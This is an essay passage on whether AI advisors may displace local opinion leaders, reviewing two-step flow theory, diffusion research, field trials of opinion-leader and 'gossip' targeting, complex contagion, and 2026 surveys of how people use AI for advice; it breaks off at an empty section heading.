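# Will AI advisors displace local opinion leaders in how beliefs spread?

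## Two-step flow and the spread of innovations: the background

Opinion leadership is informal influence over what other people believe and do. A local opinion leader is someone whose acquaintances regularly seek and follow their advice on some subject. Opinion leaders usually hold no office. They are people such as a farmer whose neighbours watch his fields, or a nurse whom many in her congregation ask about their medicines. Social scientists have studied opinion leaders since the 1940s, in two fields that at first knew little of each other. Communication researchers wanted to know how newspapers and radio change minds. Rural sociologists wanted to know why some farmers adopt a better seed ten years later than others, and their work grew into the study of how new practices and ideas spread through a population over time, known as the diffusion of innovations.

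Suppose a mother has seen a new vaccine in the news and is unsure whether her daughter should get it. A nurse at her church knows about the girl's asthma and has daughters of her own, and the mother could ask her on Sunday. She could also ask an AI advisor (a general-purpose AI assistant that people use for information or advice) tonight, with as many questions as she likes. If many mothers do that, does the nurse lose her influence over what the congregation believes about vaccines? And since everyone would be consulting the same few AI models, would the congregation's beliefs be better or worse?

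The answer depends a good deal on what the nurse was doing for them before.

### Erie County and Decatur

In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, with Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet, studied how Americans decided whom to vote for in that year's presidential election. They interviewed 2,400 voters in Erie County, Ohio, in four groups of 600, and went back to one group every month from May to November. Interviewing the same people repeatedly, known as the panel method, was new. It let the researchers catch a change of mind soon after it happened and ask what had caused it.

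The few Erie County voters who changed their minds credited "other people" as often as radio or newspapers, according to *His Master's Voice* (2022) by Elihu Katz, a pupil of Lazarsfeld's who became the main chronicler of this research. This did not fit the theory of mass society, which was popular at the time. As Katz describes it in *Where Are Opinion Leaders Leading Us?* (2015), the theory held that modern people were uprooted and isolated from one another, and so were easy targets for any politician or advertiser with access to a newspaper or radio station. Later accounts tend to overstate the Erie County finding. *The Two-Step Flow Theory in the Digital Age* (2025), a review of about 60 studies, reports that talking with opinion leaders affected votes more than the media did, whereas Katz reports a tie among a small number of voters.

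Lazarsfeld's team also suspected that the influential voters followed the campaign in the media more closely than the people they influenced did. This led the team to propose the two-step flow, the claim that ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders and from them to everyone else. The claim was still a guess when *The People's Choice* appeared in 1944, because the researchers had relied almost entirely on people's own reports of whether they were influential.

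The study in Decatur, Illinois, which Katz and Lazarsfeld published as *Personal Influence* in 1955, was an attempt to do better. Interviewers questioned more than 700 women about shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. When a woman said somebody had influenced a decision, they asked for that person's name and address and interviewed them too. (Katz later called the assumption that people would hand over such names "now outrageous".) The paired interviews supported the guess about media use. They also showed that the leaders were ordinary people, found in every social class, whose influence was mostly limited to particular subjects. Young women led older ones in fashion, while husbands led wives in politics. Katz points out that interest in a subject was necessary for influence in it but not enough.

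Katz's *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957) reported that successive studies had largely corroborated the hypothesis and considerably refined it. Probably the best designed of these was his study with James Coleman and Herbert Menzel of how doctors in four Midwestern towns took up a new antibiotic. The researchers found the date of each doctor's first prescription in pharmacy records, rather than relying on memory, and asked every doctor to name his closest colleagues. The doctors whom many others named were the earliest to prescribe the drug, and close colleagues tended to start at about the same time. Use of the drug climbed slowly and then took off among doctors whom at least one colleague had named as a friend, but it never took off among the isolated ones.

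In *Media Sociology* (1978), the sociologist Todd Gitlin attacked the whole school behind the theory for measuring short-term changes in individual attitudes and concluding from them that the media matter little. Katz restates the most damaging part of the charge, which is that if opinion leaders merely pass on what they got from the newspaper, the influence is the newspaper's and the leaders only hide it. He replies that a leader can also be a critic, who protects the group by filtering and disputing what the media say, but he concedes that this view of leaders is mostly untested. Almost the same dispute applies to AI, with the model in the newspaper's place.

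### Hybrid corn and the stages of adoption

Rural sociologists had meanwhile come to much the same view by studying the spread of hybrid corn. Hybrid seed reached Iowa farmers in the late 1920s and gave better yields than the seed they saved from their own fields, but they had to buy it again every year. Bryce Ryan and his assistant Neal Gross interviewed farmers in two communities, which Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change* identifies as Scranton and Grand Junction, and published the study in 1943. In their longer bulletin, *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, they called the spread extremely rapid by the standards of farming, though some farmers were using the seed ten years before others.

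*Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003), the field's standard textbook, reports that all but two of 259 farmers adopted hybrid corn between 1928 and 1941. Only 10 percent had adopted it by 1933, but 40 percent had by 1936. Adoption then continued to rise, slowing as fewer hold-outs remained, which produced an S-shaped curve over time. An average farmer took about nine years from first hearing of the seed to planting nothing else, including three or four years after first trying it on a small plot. Farmers had typically first heard of hybrid corn from a salesman, but they most often named neighbours when explaining what had persuaded them.

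Rogers complains that the two sociologists never asked which other farmers each man had talked to, although they were interviewing whole communities and could easily have done so. They instead inferred neighbours' influence from what farmers recalled. *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* gives a rival account of the curve, in which hybrid corn had no clear economic advantage as late as 1936. On this account, the early adoptions owed more to a sustained campaign by the Department of Agriculture, whose head, Wallace, had founded the leading seed company and still had money in it, and later adopters followed because of the droughts of the mid-1930s. If so, a central campaign and bad weather could have produced much of the S-shaped curve without local leaders. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Rogers also says salesmen mattered most to early adopters and neighbours to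 late ones. But an S-shaped curve on its own is weak evidence of peer influence, and this will also be true of any curve of AI adoption.

The division of labour between sources has stronger support than this one case. Bohlen and Beal (1957), in *The Diffusion Process*, pooled 35 studies of farm families and split adoption into awareness, interest, evaluation, trial and adoption. In the first two stages, more people named the mass media than any other source. Neighbours and friends came first at evaluation, when farmers consider whether the idea would work on their own land, and at the later stages. Government agencies ranked second throughout and salesmen last. Corn was an exception at the awareness stage, and a companion bulletin, *How Farm People Accept New Ideas*, notes that salesmen can matter there when the new idea involves a commercial product. Bohlen and Beal explain the pattern by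 trust, saying that farmers suspected the media and the dealers of pushing ideas in order to sell something.

Rogers recast the sequence as five stages that later writers have mostly kept:

- knowledge, when a person learns that the innovation exists and roughly how it works;
- persuasion, when he or she forms an attitude to it;
- decision, to adopt or reject;
- implementation, when the person puts it to use;
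- confirmation, when he or she looks for reassurance and may still reverse course.

People learn about an innovation from the media, but their peers persuade them. He explains that at the persuasion stage a person wants to know whether the innovation will be good for someone in her particular situation, and media messages are too general to tell her. He adds that most people do not decide by reading scientific studies, but rely on the verdict of somebody like themselves who has tried the innovation.

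Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Talk between similar people is easier and, Rogers argues, more persuasive. But two people who know exactly the same things about a vaccine have nothing to tell each other about it. The ideal adviser is therefore like the person she advises in everything except that she knows more about the subject. A nurse talking to members of her own church comes close. Homophily also makes influence hard to measure, because friends who hold the same opinion may have persuaded each other, or may have become friends because they already agreed. Katz notes that what looks like influence in a survey is sometimes only people choosing friends who are like them.

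Two cases in Rogers show the effects of local influence. In the Peruvian village of Los Molinas, a health worker spent two years urging 200 families to boil their drinking water, and eleven took it up. By local custom, only the sick drank boiled water. The health worker concentrated on women such as one who boiled her water only because the village thought her sickly, and one whom she did persuade but whom the village treated as an outsider. The other housewives took neither as a model, and the health worker had ignored the women they did copy. One failure cannot prove that those women would have made the difference; that would take trials. The second case is a study of 24 Korean villages where a national programme had promoted the same range of contraceptives for ten years. In one village, 51 percent adopted the intrauterine device and one person had a vasectomy; in another, 23 percent chose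 vasectomy; in a third, everyone who adopted anything took the pill. Rogers attributes the differences to village norms, which opinion leaders typically embody.

### From two steps to many, or to one

Researchers have revised nearly every part of the original account. Katz himself notes that two steps are probably too few, that leaders and followers often swap roles, that some people belong to no network, and that the first to try something new is often not the person others listen to. Farm studies had already shown the last of these points. Bohlen and Beal found that neighbours watched the innovators but seldom went to them for advice. The informal leaders were only slightly ahead of their followers. They had to be sure that an idea worked before they adopted it, and their followers looked elsewhere after two or three failures.

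A more radical revision removes opinion leaders from the model. Bennett and Manheim (2006), in *The One-Step Flow of Communication*, argued that American public communication was moving from two steps to one, as senders learned to aim refined messages directly at individuals. They attributed this shift to changes in both society and technology. Bennett and Iyengar (2008) argued that the two-step flow described a country where many people belonged to parties, churches, unions and service organisations, and that the theory may not hold without such widespread membership. Katz disagreed sharply, arguing that people need interpreters more when the supply of information is more complicated.

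The evidence so far is mixed. *The Two-Step Flow Theory in the Digital Age* surveys research that describes direct flows through search engines and personal feeds, but also long chains of sharing and a new class of intermediaries, online influencers, whose followers feel that they know them. This feeling is older than the internet. During the Second World War, the singer Kate Smith sold war bonds over the radio to millions of Americans who regarded her as something like a mother. Influencers are evidence that people still want to listen to a person, but they are poor evidence that people still listen to a local opinion leader such as a nurse, who can lose her following to an influencer as well as to an AI advisor.

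An AI advisor fits none of these categories well. It reaches millions of people, like a broadcaster, but the mother hears from it because she asked. It can also take her daughter's age and asthma into account, which removes the reason Rogers gave for the media's weakness at the persuasion stage. The reason Bohlen and Beal gave still applies, since people may wonder what the company behind the advisor is trying to sell them.

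### Three things that could happen to the nurse

The mother could bypass the nurse by asking the AI, making up her mind and never raising the subject in church. Showing this would take repeated interviews with the same people, as in Erie County, in which fewer of them over time named an acquaintance as the one who settled a decision and more named an AI. Cases where the nurse and the AI disagreed would be stronger evidence, because we could see whose advice the mother followed. Heavy use of AI would not be enough, because the AI may have replaced a leaflet or a search engine at the knowledge stage without changing the nurse's role.

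Or the nurse could become a relay. The mother asks her as before, and she passes on what the AI told her. A survey of mothers would miss this, because they would still be getting their advice from the nurse. The classic farm data have the same gap, since Bohlen and Beal did not try to trace where the neighbours had got their information. To detect a relay, researchers have to interview the adviser too, as the Decatur team did. Relaying would also make the Korean villages begin to look alike, so researchers could check whether nurses who have never met but use the same model start to give the same advice, including the model's mistakes. They could also check whether advice changes soon after a model update without any local experience to explain it.

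The remaining possibility is that the nurse keeps her role and uses the AI as a tool. She looks things up faster, but sets the AI's answer aside when she has information it lacks, for instance that the local clinic is out of the vaccine until spring. If so, her advice would differ from the AI's answer where local facts call for it, and the congregation would follow her advice. An experiment could test fairly directly whether opinion leaders use AI as a tool or just relay its answers, by giving them AI answers that contain harmless errors and counting how many of the errors reach the people they advise.

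Displacement here means that local opinion leaders lose influence to AI. It covers both the nurse who is bypassed and the nurse who merely repeats what the AI says. The nurse who repeats may also end up bypassed. Rogers observed that when outside agencies lean too heavily on opinion leaders, the leaders start to look like agency staff and their followers stop believing them. A nurse who visibly reads her answers off a phone could lose influence in the same way, because the mother has a phone too and can ask the AI herself. All three outcomes can occur at once in one town, and even in one person, who may repeat the AI on dosage but overrule it on which clinic to trust.

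## What local opinion leaders do and how much it matters

When the nurse advises the mother about a vaccine, she does at least five distinct things at once, and an AI advisor could take over some of them without affecting the others.

The simplest thing local opinion leaders do is pass on news. A nurse, for example, might let people know that the clinic gives the new vaccine on Thursday afternoons. This works even if they don't trust her judgement, as long as she talks to a lot of people.

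She also adapts general advice to local conditions. In Malawi the Ministry of Agriculture promotes pit planting, in which farmers sow maize in shallow pits that hold water. Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021) mention in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* that the ministry recommends it only for flat land. On a slope, farmers have to dig the pits differently, which the ministry's field staff had not learned to do. A farmer on a hillside therefore needs somebody who knows both the technique and the local terrain. Doctors rely on each other similarly. *A cluster randomized trial to assess the impact of opinion leader endorsed evidence summaries* describes leading local physicians as people whom their colleagues trust to evaluate medical innovations "within the local context".

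Local opinion leaders also vouch for advice, which puts their reputations at risk. If the nurse tells the mother to go ahead and the vaccine turns out badly, the congregation will remember who recommended it. The farmers in Bohlen and Beal's studies stopped following an informal leader after two or three failures. A person with that much to lose has a reason to check before she speaks, so her recommendation is better evidence than the same words on a leaflet.

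Leaders also show that a practice is socially acceptable, and they can do this without giving advice. The housewives of Los Molinas had heard plenty about boiling water, but nobody they looked up to did it. Leaders in medicine make a new practice easier to observe and less risky to try, according to *Gathering opinion leader data for a tailored implementation intervention in secondary healthcare*.

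Finally, leaders carry local experience back to the source. The nurse tells the clinic that most mothers work on Thursday afternoons, and the clinic moves the session. The trials described below did not measure this function, though one benefited from a similar exchange. *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) reports that two-way communication with communities in Honduras influenced which health goals the trial pursued.

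One person often does all five, but not always. A village gossip may reach everybody without persuading anyone, while a respected elder may seldom speak to anyone outside his family. This helps researchers, who can recruit gossips and elders separately and compare the results.

### Leaders in hospitals

The largest body of trials comes from medicine, where the leaders are mostly doctors and the followers are their colleagues. Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Local opinion leaders*, reviewed 24 randomised studies for Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews of medical research. The studies covered more than 3,000 health professionals and 29,000 patients, and tested whether recruiting a local leader brought professionals closer to evidence-based practice, such as prescribing a recommended drug.

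The reviewers subtracted the change in compliance where there was no leader from the change where there was one. For example, if half of patients in all hospitals get the right drug at the start, and a year later 65 percent get it in hospitals with a leader and 54 percent in the others, the difference is 11 percentage points. Across the 18 studies with usable data, the median difference was 10.8 percentage points, so roughly one more patient in ten received the recommended care.

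This effect is respectable but varies a great deal across studies. The middle half ranged from 3.5 to 14.6 points. In the five studies that compared leaders alone with doing nothing, the median was about 9 points and the middle half extended slightly below zero. *Gathering opinion leader data* gives the full range for an earlier edition of the review, from a 15 percent fall in compliance to a 72 percent rise. No study reported costs, and only three provided usable data on whether patients did better. Flodgren and colleagues rated the certainty of that patient evidence as very low.

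It is also unclear how much of the effect came from opinion leadership. *Changing hearts and minds* (2024) points out that Rogers defined it as informal influence, whereas the leaders in these trials often ran tutorials, taught formal sessions and sent out educational material. Some of the effect of a popular surgeon's lecture would presumably remain if an unpopular surgeon gave it. *'It depends'*, an overview of 86 systematic reviews, calls the usefulness of the Cochrane review questionable because the review cannot show what an effective leader is or does. That seems too harsh for present purposes. Someone who wants to run such a programme needs to know what the leaders did, but the average still suggests that a trusted colleague can change a noticeable share of decisions, even among highly trained people with access to journals and guidelines.

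### The antibiotic study again

The older evidence on doctors has held up less well. Coleman, Katz and Menzel's study of the antibiotic tetracycline was for decades the standard evidence that doctors follow their colleagues. But the drug's makers had also marketed it aggressively. In *Medical Innovation Revisited* (2001), Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien added advertising figures from the time to the original data. They argued that the study didn't show doctors following their colleagues, because the effect disappeared once they controlled for marketing.

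They also argued that nobody should have expected much influence in this case, because tetracycline closely resembled antibiotics doctors already prescribed. Trying it carried little risk, so doctors had little reason to ask a friend first.

The original was among the best of the early studies, so the reanalysis seriously weakens the early evidence. The dispute over hybrid corn is similar, since a government campaign may explain part of what looked like neighbours' influence. But if colleagues did not matter for tetracycline because the drug was familiar, they should matter more when a drug is unfamiliar or dangerous. Van den Bulte later found some support for this with Raghuram Iyengar and Thomas Valente. Their study of a more recent prescription drug, *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (2011), found that doctors influenced each other even after controlling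 for marketing. Doctors who prescribed a lot of the drug influenced their colleagues more, as one would expect if the colleagues wanted to learn from others' experience with the drug and not just hear news of it.

### Popular men and safer sex

The contrast between early success and later failure is sharpest in HIV prevention. Jeffrey Kelly and colleagues recruited popular men from the gay bars of a small American city and trained them to recommend safer sex to their friends in ordinary conversation (*HIV Risk Behavior Reduction Following Intervention with Key Opinion Leaders of Population*, 1991). The researchers mainly wanted to change what seemed normal, since most of the friends had presumably heard of condoms. The share of men who reported unprotected anal intercourse in the previous two months fell from 36.9 to 27.5 percent, while two comparison cities saw little or no change. Kelly's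 team repeated the result in other cities, and later in a randomised trial across eight cities.

The US National Institute of Mental Health then paid for a much larger test in China, India, Peru, Russia and Zimbabwe (*Results of the NIMH Collaborative HIV/Sexually Transmitted Disease Prevention Trial*, 2010). The researchers recruited popular people in places such as markets, wine shops and student dormitories, and followed more than 18,000 participants for two years. Risky sex declined about as much where they had not recruited leaders as where they had, and the rate of new infections did not differ significantly.

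One explanation is that people at the comparison sites also received education, testing and treatment for sexually transmitted infections, which may have produced most of the change that popular friends could have. Another is that the American results depended heavily on their setting, a close community facing a lethal epidemic. A third is that men who had heard their friends praise condoms for months became more willing to say they used them. The trial in five countries does not settle which explanation is right, but under any of them it would be a mistake to treat Kelly's figures as typical of how much leaders can change a norm.

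### Gossips, elders and trusted people

In hospitals and bars, it is hard to tell which of a leader's functions produces the effect. Two trials in India came closer to separating them. In the first, reported in *Using Gossips to Spread Information* (2019), Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues told a few households in each of 213 villages in Karnataka about a raffle. Anyone who rang a free number would win cash or a mobile phone, and the prizes did not depend on how many people entered, so nobody had a reason to keep quiet. In some villages the economists picked the households at random. In others they told respected elders, and in others they told "gossips", people whom other villagers had named as good at spreading news.

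An average of 11.7 households called from villages where Banerjee and colleagues had contacted gossips, compared with 8.1 where they had contacted random households and 6.9 where they had contacted elders. The gap between gossips and random households could easily be chance (p = 0.19), but some of the random households were also gossips. When the researchers compared villages where they had reached at least one gossip with villages where they had reached none, reaching a gossip added 3.8 calls, a rise of 65 percent (p = 0.04). These figures exclude one village where a resident put up posters that produced 106 calls.

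The raffle comes about as close as a field experiment can to isolating the spread of news. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2014) say in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, an earlier version of the paper, that they designed the offer so that people could take it up without trusting anyone. The elders may therefore have done poorly only because they thought a raffle was beneath them.

The second trial dealt with a more important matter, vaccination. In each of 521 villages in the state of Haryana, the researchers recruited six people to spread word of monthly vaccination sessions. They chose the six at random or by asking villagers who spreads news well (the "gossips"), whose advice people trust, or who fits both descriptions. With randomly chosen people, 18.1 children came to a typical session and received at least one shot. Gossips brought 4.9 more, a gain of about 27 percent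 (the paper's abstract gives 22) that lasted the whole year. Trusted people brought only 1.8 more than random ones, and trusted gossips 2.4 more. Neither of these two gains is statistically distinguishable from zero or from the gossips' gain.

This is some evidence against the view that opinion leadership rests mainly on vouching. Parents deciding whether to vaccinate a child might be expected to care a good deal about trust, yet selecting messengers for trust had no detectable benefit. The trusted people seem to have talked less. Of them, 37 percent said they interacted with others very often, compared with 46 percent of the gossips. Banerjee and colleagues' earlier study of how microfinance spread in Indian villages is consistent with this, since it could not rule out that friends only passed on information and that their endorsement had no effect.

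Still, the gossips may have succeeded partly because they vouched for the information they spread. They were richer and better educated than random villagers, and more of them held some official post. In Karnataka, their position in the network did not fully explain why they did better, and the researchers suggest that villagers may also have been naming people whom others listen to.

Text messages are the nearest thing in this trial to advice that bypasses local people. In some villages the programme also texted reminders to a third or two thirds of the families who had already brought a child to a session, on average 34 or 68 families. All of these families had a child who needed a shot, but Banerjee and colleagues could not detect any effect from the texts, and six talkative neighbours had more effect. A one-way text is a poor stand-in for an AI advisor that answers questions, but the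 result shows that getting the right facts to the right parent is sometimes not enough.

Gossips alone may not be enough either. *Selecting the Most Effective Nudge* (Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2021) analysed 75 combinations of measures in 915 Haryana villages, using a method that merges near-identical combinations and discards ineffective ones. It discarded gossips, payments to parents and text messages when each was used alone. The best policy combined all three, with payments that grew as a child received more shots, and it raised vaccinations by 44 percent. The villages in the smaller trial had also received various mixtures of payments and messages, so the 27 percent gain probably shows what gossips add to a programme that already offers people something.

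### How villagers know whom to ask

It is a little surprising that the villagers could name the right people. Nearly half of a random sample in Karnataka could not even guess whether two other residents of their village had a social tie. Banerjee and colleagues offer a neat explanation. Let $w_{ij}$ be the probability that villager $i$ passes a piece of news to villager $j$ in one round of talk. The matrix $w^2$ then covers news that travels through one go-between, $w^3$ covers two go-betweens, and so on. Over $T$ rounds, the entries of

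$$H = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w^t$$

give the expected number of times that $j$ hears a piece of news that started with $i$. Adding up everything in row $i$ gives that villager's diffusion centrality, which measures how widely her news travels. Column $j$ lists what one listener hears from each of the others.

Banerjee and colleagues proved that if people pass on news often enough, and talk continues for long enough, each listener's count of how often she hears each person's news will rank everyone in the same order as diffusion centrality, a measure of how well placed they are to spread news. A villager can therefore identify the best-placed people by noticing whose news keeps reaching her, even if she knows almost nothing about who talks to whom. The economists stress that this is only a possible explanation of how villagers know who is well placed. It also requires villagers to hear whose news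 it is. Villagers who got most of their news from an AI would have less to count, and might gradually lose track of who their opinion leaders are.

### Friends of friends in Honduras

Airoldi and Christakis tested a cheaper way of finding well-connected people. It uses the friendship paradox, which is that your friends have, on average, more friends than you do. In a village of five where one woman knows the other four and they know only her, the average villager has 1.6 friends. If you ask a randomly chosen villager to name a friend, four times out of five she will name the woman in the middle, so the people you reach this way have 3.4 friends on average.

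The trial covered 24,702 people in 176 remote villages. Health workers visited selected households for 22 months to teach them about pregnancy and infant care. The researchers varied the share of households visited, from none to all, and chose those households either at random or by asking randomly chosen households to nominate a friend. Two years after the start, they measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitude and practice among villagers, including those who had received no visits.

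Targeting nominated friends worked better than targeting random households on 34 of the 117 outcomes. On those 34, the programme needed to teach 7.4 percent fewer households, on average, to match the result of teaching everyone. Not every selected household got its visits, and when Airoldi and Christakis allowed for this, the advantage appeared on 93 outcomes but fell to 2.9 percent. These gains are small, but nominated friends are very different from opinion leaders, being only somewhat better connected than average. The teaching itself also had a clear direct effect on only 33 of the outcomes.

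Influence depended on what was spreading. Knowledge spread more easily than practices, but practices gained more when a larger share of the village was taught. Airoldi and Christakis suggest that one person may be enough to pass on a list of danger signs in pregnancy, whereas a woman may want to hear from several people before she goes to a clinic to give birth.

### When one contact is not enough

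Damon Centola and Michael Macy introduced the usual terms for this difference in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007). A simple contagion, such as measles or a piece of news, needs only one contact to spread. In a complex contagion, a person adopts an idea only after several contacts have confirmed it. Centola and Macy gave four reasons why people might wait. A practice may be worth more when others use it too, as with a telephone. A surprising claim is more believable when several people make it. A practice that looks odd becomes legitimate once enough people do it, and excitement builds in crowds. They insisted that the number of different sources matters, so hearing the same thing five times from one friend counts as only one source.

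The distinction matters because much of the case against opinion leaders concerns simple contagion, in which one contact is enough to pass something on. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi, as summarised by Beaman and colleagues, showed that in this case, if people keep talking, informing a few extra people at random works better than identifying central ones, because the news soon reaches the centre of the network anyway.

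In *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, Duncan Watts and Peter Dodds (2007) made a broader case against the importance of influential people, one that does not depend on simple contagion. They simulated populations in which a person adopts an opinion once a large enough share of their contacts has done so, and compared cascades started by someone in the most influential tenth with cascades started by an average person. Influential people set off larger cascades, but under most conditions only modestly larger. Having enough easily influenced people in the population mattered more.

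Simulations cannot show how much real leaders matter, and in the basic model an influential person has more contacts but no better judgement and no reputation. Watts and Dodds doubted that a special minority drives large shifts in opinion, but they did not doubt that people influence each other. Their model allows for a nurse who affects forty families without setting off a cascade. If they are right, most of what AI could displace is everyday advice from many ordinary people.

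The best field evidence that contagion can be complex comes from Malawi. Beaman and colleagues worked in 200 villages where hardly anyone used pit planting. In each village, the ministry's extension agents, who may each be responsible for 30 to 50 villages, trained two farmers. In a quarter of the villages, the agents chose the farmers themselves, as they normally would. In others, the researchers chose them by running simulations on maps of who discussed farming with whom. If farmers need to hear from two people, the best pair are usually both near the centre of the network, where they share many contacts. If hearing from one person is enough, it is better to train one central farmer and one on the edge. In the remaining villages, the researchers used the distance between houses as a cheap substitute for the map.

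By the third year, at least one farmer besides those trained had taken up pit planting in 85 percent of the villages where two central farmers were trained. This happened in only 54 percent of the villages where the agents chose whom to train, even though they knew the farmers and could judge their motivation. The figure for the other two selection methods was 73 percent, which is not reliably different from 85. Overall adoption was much lower. About 11 percent of farmers used the technique in the villages with two central farmers, against 7.5 percent in the agents' villages, and that gap could be due to chance.

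Beaman and colleagues also compared farmers who knew both trained farmers with similar farmers whose contacts had not received training. In the first year, knowing two trained farmers raised the share who said they knew how to do pit planting by 6.2 percentage points, from a base of about 6 percent. Knowing only one had no clear effect. In the second year, knowing two trained farmers raised adoption by 3.9 points and knowing one raised it by 1.2, though the difference is not statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence suggestive, which seems right. Central farmers could also have done better for other reasons.

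### A street of eight mothers

A small example shows how much the threshold matters. Eight mothers live along a street, numbered 1 to 8, and each is friends with the two nearest mothers on each side. Suppose each mother has her child vaccinated once one friend has done so. If mothers 1 and 8 go first, 2, 3, 6 and 7 follow in the first week, and 4 and 5 in the second.

Now suppose each mother waits until two of her friends have vaccinated. If 1 and 8 start, nobody follows, because nobody is friends with both. If 1 and 2 start, mother 3 follows in the first week, since she knows both. Mother 4 then knows two vaccinating mothers and follows, and the spread continues down the street until it reaches 8 in the sixth week. In a less regular network, it may stop before reaching everyone. Beaman and colleagues give the example of a village of eight farmers in which, with a threshold of two, 40 percent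 of the possible starting pairs persuade nobody, and even the best pairs reach only three of the other six.

If every mother on the street has an AI advisor that recommends the vaccine, and its advice counts as much as two friends, all eight vaccinate at once and friends become irrelevant. If the AI counts as only one friend, it persuades nobody by itself. But once mother 1 vaccinates, mothers 2 and 3 each have two contacts in favor, a friend and the AI. They follow in the first week, 4 and 5 in the second, 6 and 7 in the third, and 8 in the fourth. Without the AI, a lone mother would have started nothing. Because all the mothers share the AI as a contact, it turns a complex contagion into a simple one even when it counts as only one friend.

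Whether an AI would count as a source at all depends on why the mothers were waiting. If they doubted that the vaccine was safe, an AI's answer could reasonably count as one source, though asking it again would not add a second. Beaman and colleagues' model also ties thresholds to people's reasons for waiting. In the model, learning about a new technique takes effort and may mean admitting ignorance to a neighbour, so farmers wait until enough people around them know about it to make the effort worthwhile. They need a larger number of informed contacts when each contact's information is less reliable. A patient and accurate AI could reduce the number they need.

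If the mothers were instead waiting to see whether respectable people on their street vaccinate their children, the AI's recommendation should count for little, because it doesn't live there or have children. It could truthfully tell them that half the street had vaccinated, but the reassurance would still come from the neighbours.

One AI can also be mistaken for several contacts. Suppose mother 5 hears from mothers 3 and 4 that the vaccine is safe, and takes this as two opinions. If they both got it from the same AI, she has heard one opinion twice. By Centola and Macy's standard, she should not count it as a second confirmation, but she has no way of knowing that they share a source.

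### How much there is to displace

These trials compared recruiting opinion leaders with recruiting somebody else or nobody, and none tested what happens when leaders are removed. In the Indian villages with randomly chosen messengers, the gossips were still there and presumably still spreading information. The 27 percent gain from recruiting gossips instead therefore leaves out the influence they already had. It could also overstate their influence in ordinary life, where they don't get two reminders a month to talk about vaccination, and nobody knows which error is larger.

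With that caution, a reasonable guess is that leaders' influence is moderate on average and varies widely between decisions. Where people only need to hear about something, as with the raffle, talkative neighbours can make a large proportional difference. A good notice might do as well, since the village with posters produced nine times as many calls as the average village with gossips. Where the choice is familiar and fairly safe, as with tetracycline, leaders may have almost no influence for AI advisors to displace. Recruiting the right people seems to change the care of about one patient in ten in clinical practice, and to bring in about one extra child for vaccination for every four who would have come anyway.

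Opinion leaders might have the largest effects where a practice is unfamiliar, takes substantial work and is visible to the neighbours. In some villages in Malawi, whether anyone took up pit planting seems to have depended on which two farmers were chosen. The evidence on norms is harder to interpret, because Kelly's programme lowered risky sex by a quarter in one city but a similar programme had no measurable effect across five countries. Opinion leaders probably matter more to the mother's decision about a new vaccine than they did to the spread of the antibiotic, but less than they did to pit planting. She already knows what a vaccine is, but this one is new, her daughter has asthma, and she will have to explain herself in church if it goes wrong.

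## Whether people now ask AI instead of people they know

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49 percent of American adults surveyed in February 2026 said they use chatbots such as ChatGPT, and 24 percent said they use one every day. In 2024, 33 percent said they used chatbots, although a change in the question may explain some of the rise. Such widespread use makes it possible that AI is displacing local opinion leaders, but whether it has done so depends on whom these people would have asked otherwise, which is much harder to find out.

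### Who asks AI for what

Several pollsters have asked about particular kinds of advice. KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, asked 1,343 adults around the end of February where they had looked for health advice in the past year. In May, KFF (2026) asked another 2,480 how often they use AI for it. AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026) reports a September poll on money, benefits, housing and legal problems. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports a poll of 2,000 British adults on personal matters, released in October by the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank. The Reuters Institute (2026) used a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets to study news, and its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) gives the details.

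| What people use AI for | Share | Of whom | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, ever | 20% | US adults | Pew Research Center |
| Emotional support or advice, ever | 10% | US adults | Pew Research Center |
| Physical or mental health, in the past year | 32% | US adults | KFF |
| Health information, at least monthly | 29% | US adults | KFF |
| Money, benefits, housing or legal problems, ever | 35% | UK adults | AdviceUK |
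| Personal guidance | 21% | British adults | Christian Daily International |
| News, weekly | 10% | Respondents in 48 markets | Reuters Institute |
| News, as main source | 1% | Respondents in 48 markets | Reuters Institute |

These are all shares of the whole sample, including people who never use chatbots. Among chatbot users alone, the figure for medical advice would be about 41 percent instead of 20. Some other figures come from much narrower groups. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* gives 67 percent for health and lifestyle advice, but only among people who already used AI for emotional or social purposes.

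A poll's wording matters almost as much as its base. In the same month, 20 percent of Americans said they ever use chatbots for medical advice and 32 percent said they had used AI for health in the past year. These can't be the same activity, so presumably many people who look up a symptom don't think of it as getting medical advice. British polls disagree in the same way. Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice* reports that 18 percent use AI for personal problems. A survey by the price-comparison service Uswitch, described in Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), found that 43 percent ask it about "something personal", which could mean health, money or a career. Any one of these numbers could be off by more than a factor of two.

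The trend is clearer for health than for news. The share of Americans using AI for health information at least monthly rose from 17 percent in June 2024 to 29 percent in May 2026. Weekly use of AI for news rose from 7 to 10 percent worldwide in a year, but did not rise in Britain or the United States (Press Gazette, 2026).

The Reuters Institute reports that 18 percent of the heaviest news consumers get news from chatbots weekly, compared with 7 percent of people who get news once a day. Among people who use chatbots for news, the most common use is asking follow-up questions (42 percent), and a third ask whether a source is reliable. In Lazarsfeld's account of the two-step flow, people consult those who follow the news closely. If that is still true, chatbots may be reaching political opinion leaders before their followers, and the leaders might then relay what the AI says or use it as a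 tool. This is only a guess, because the Institute does not report whether the heaviest news consumers advise anybody, but it is a reason not to assume that AI users are mainly followers.

### Where the questions would have gone

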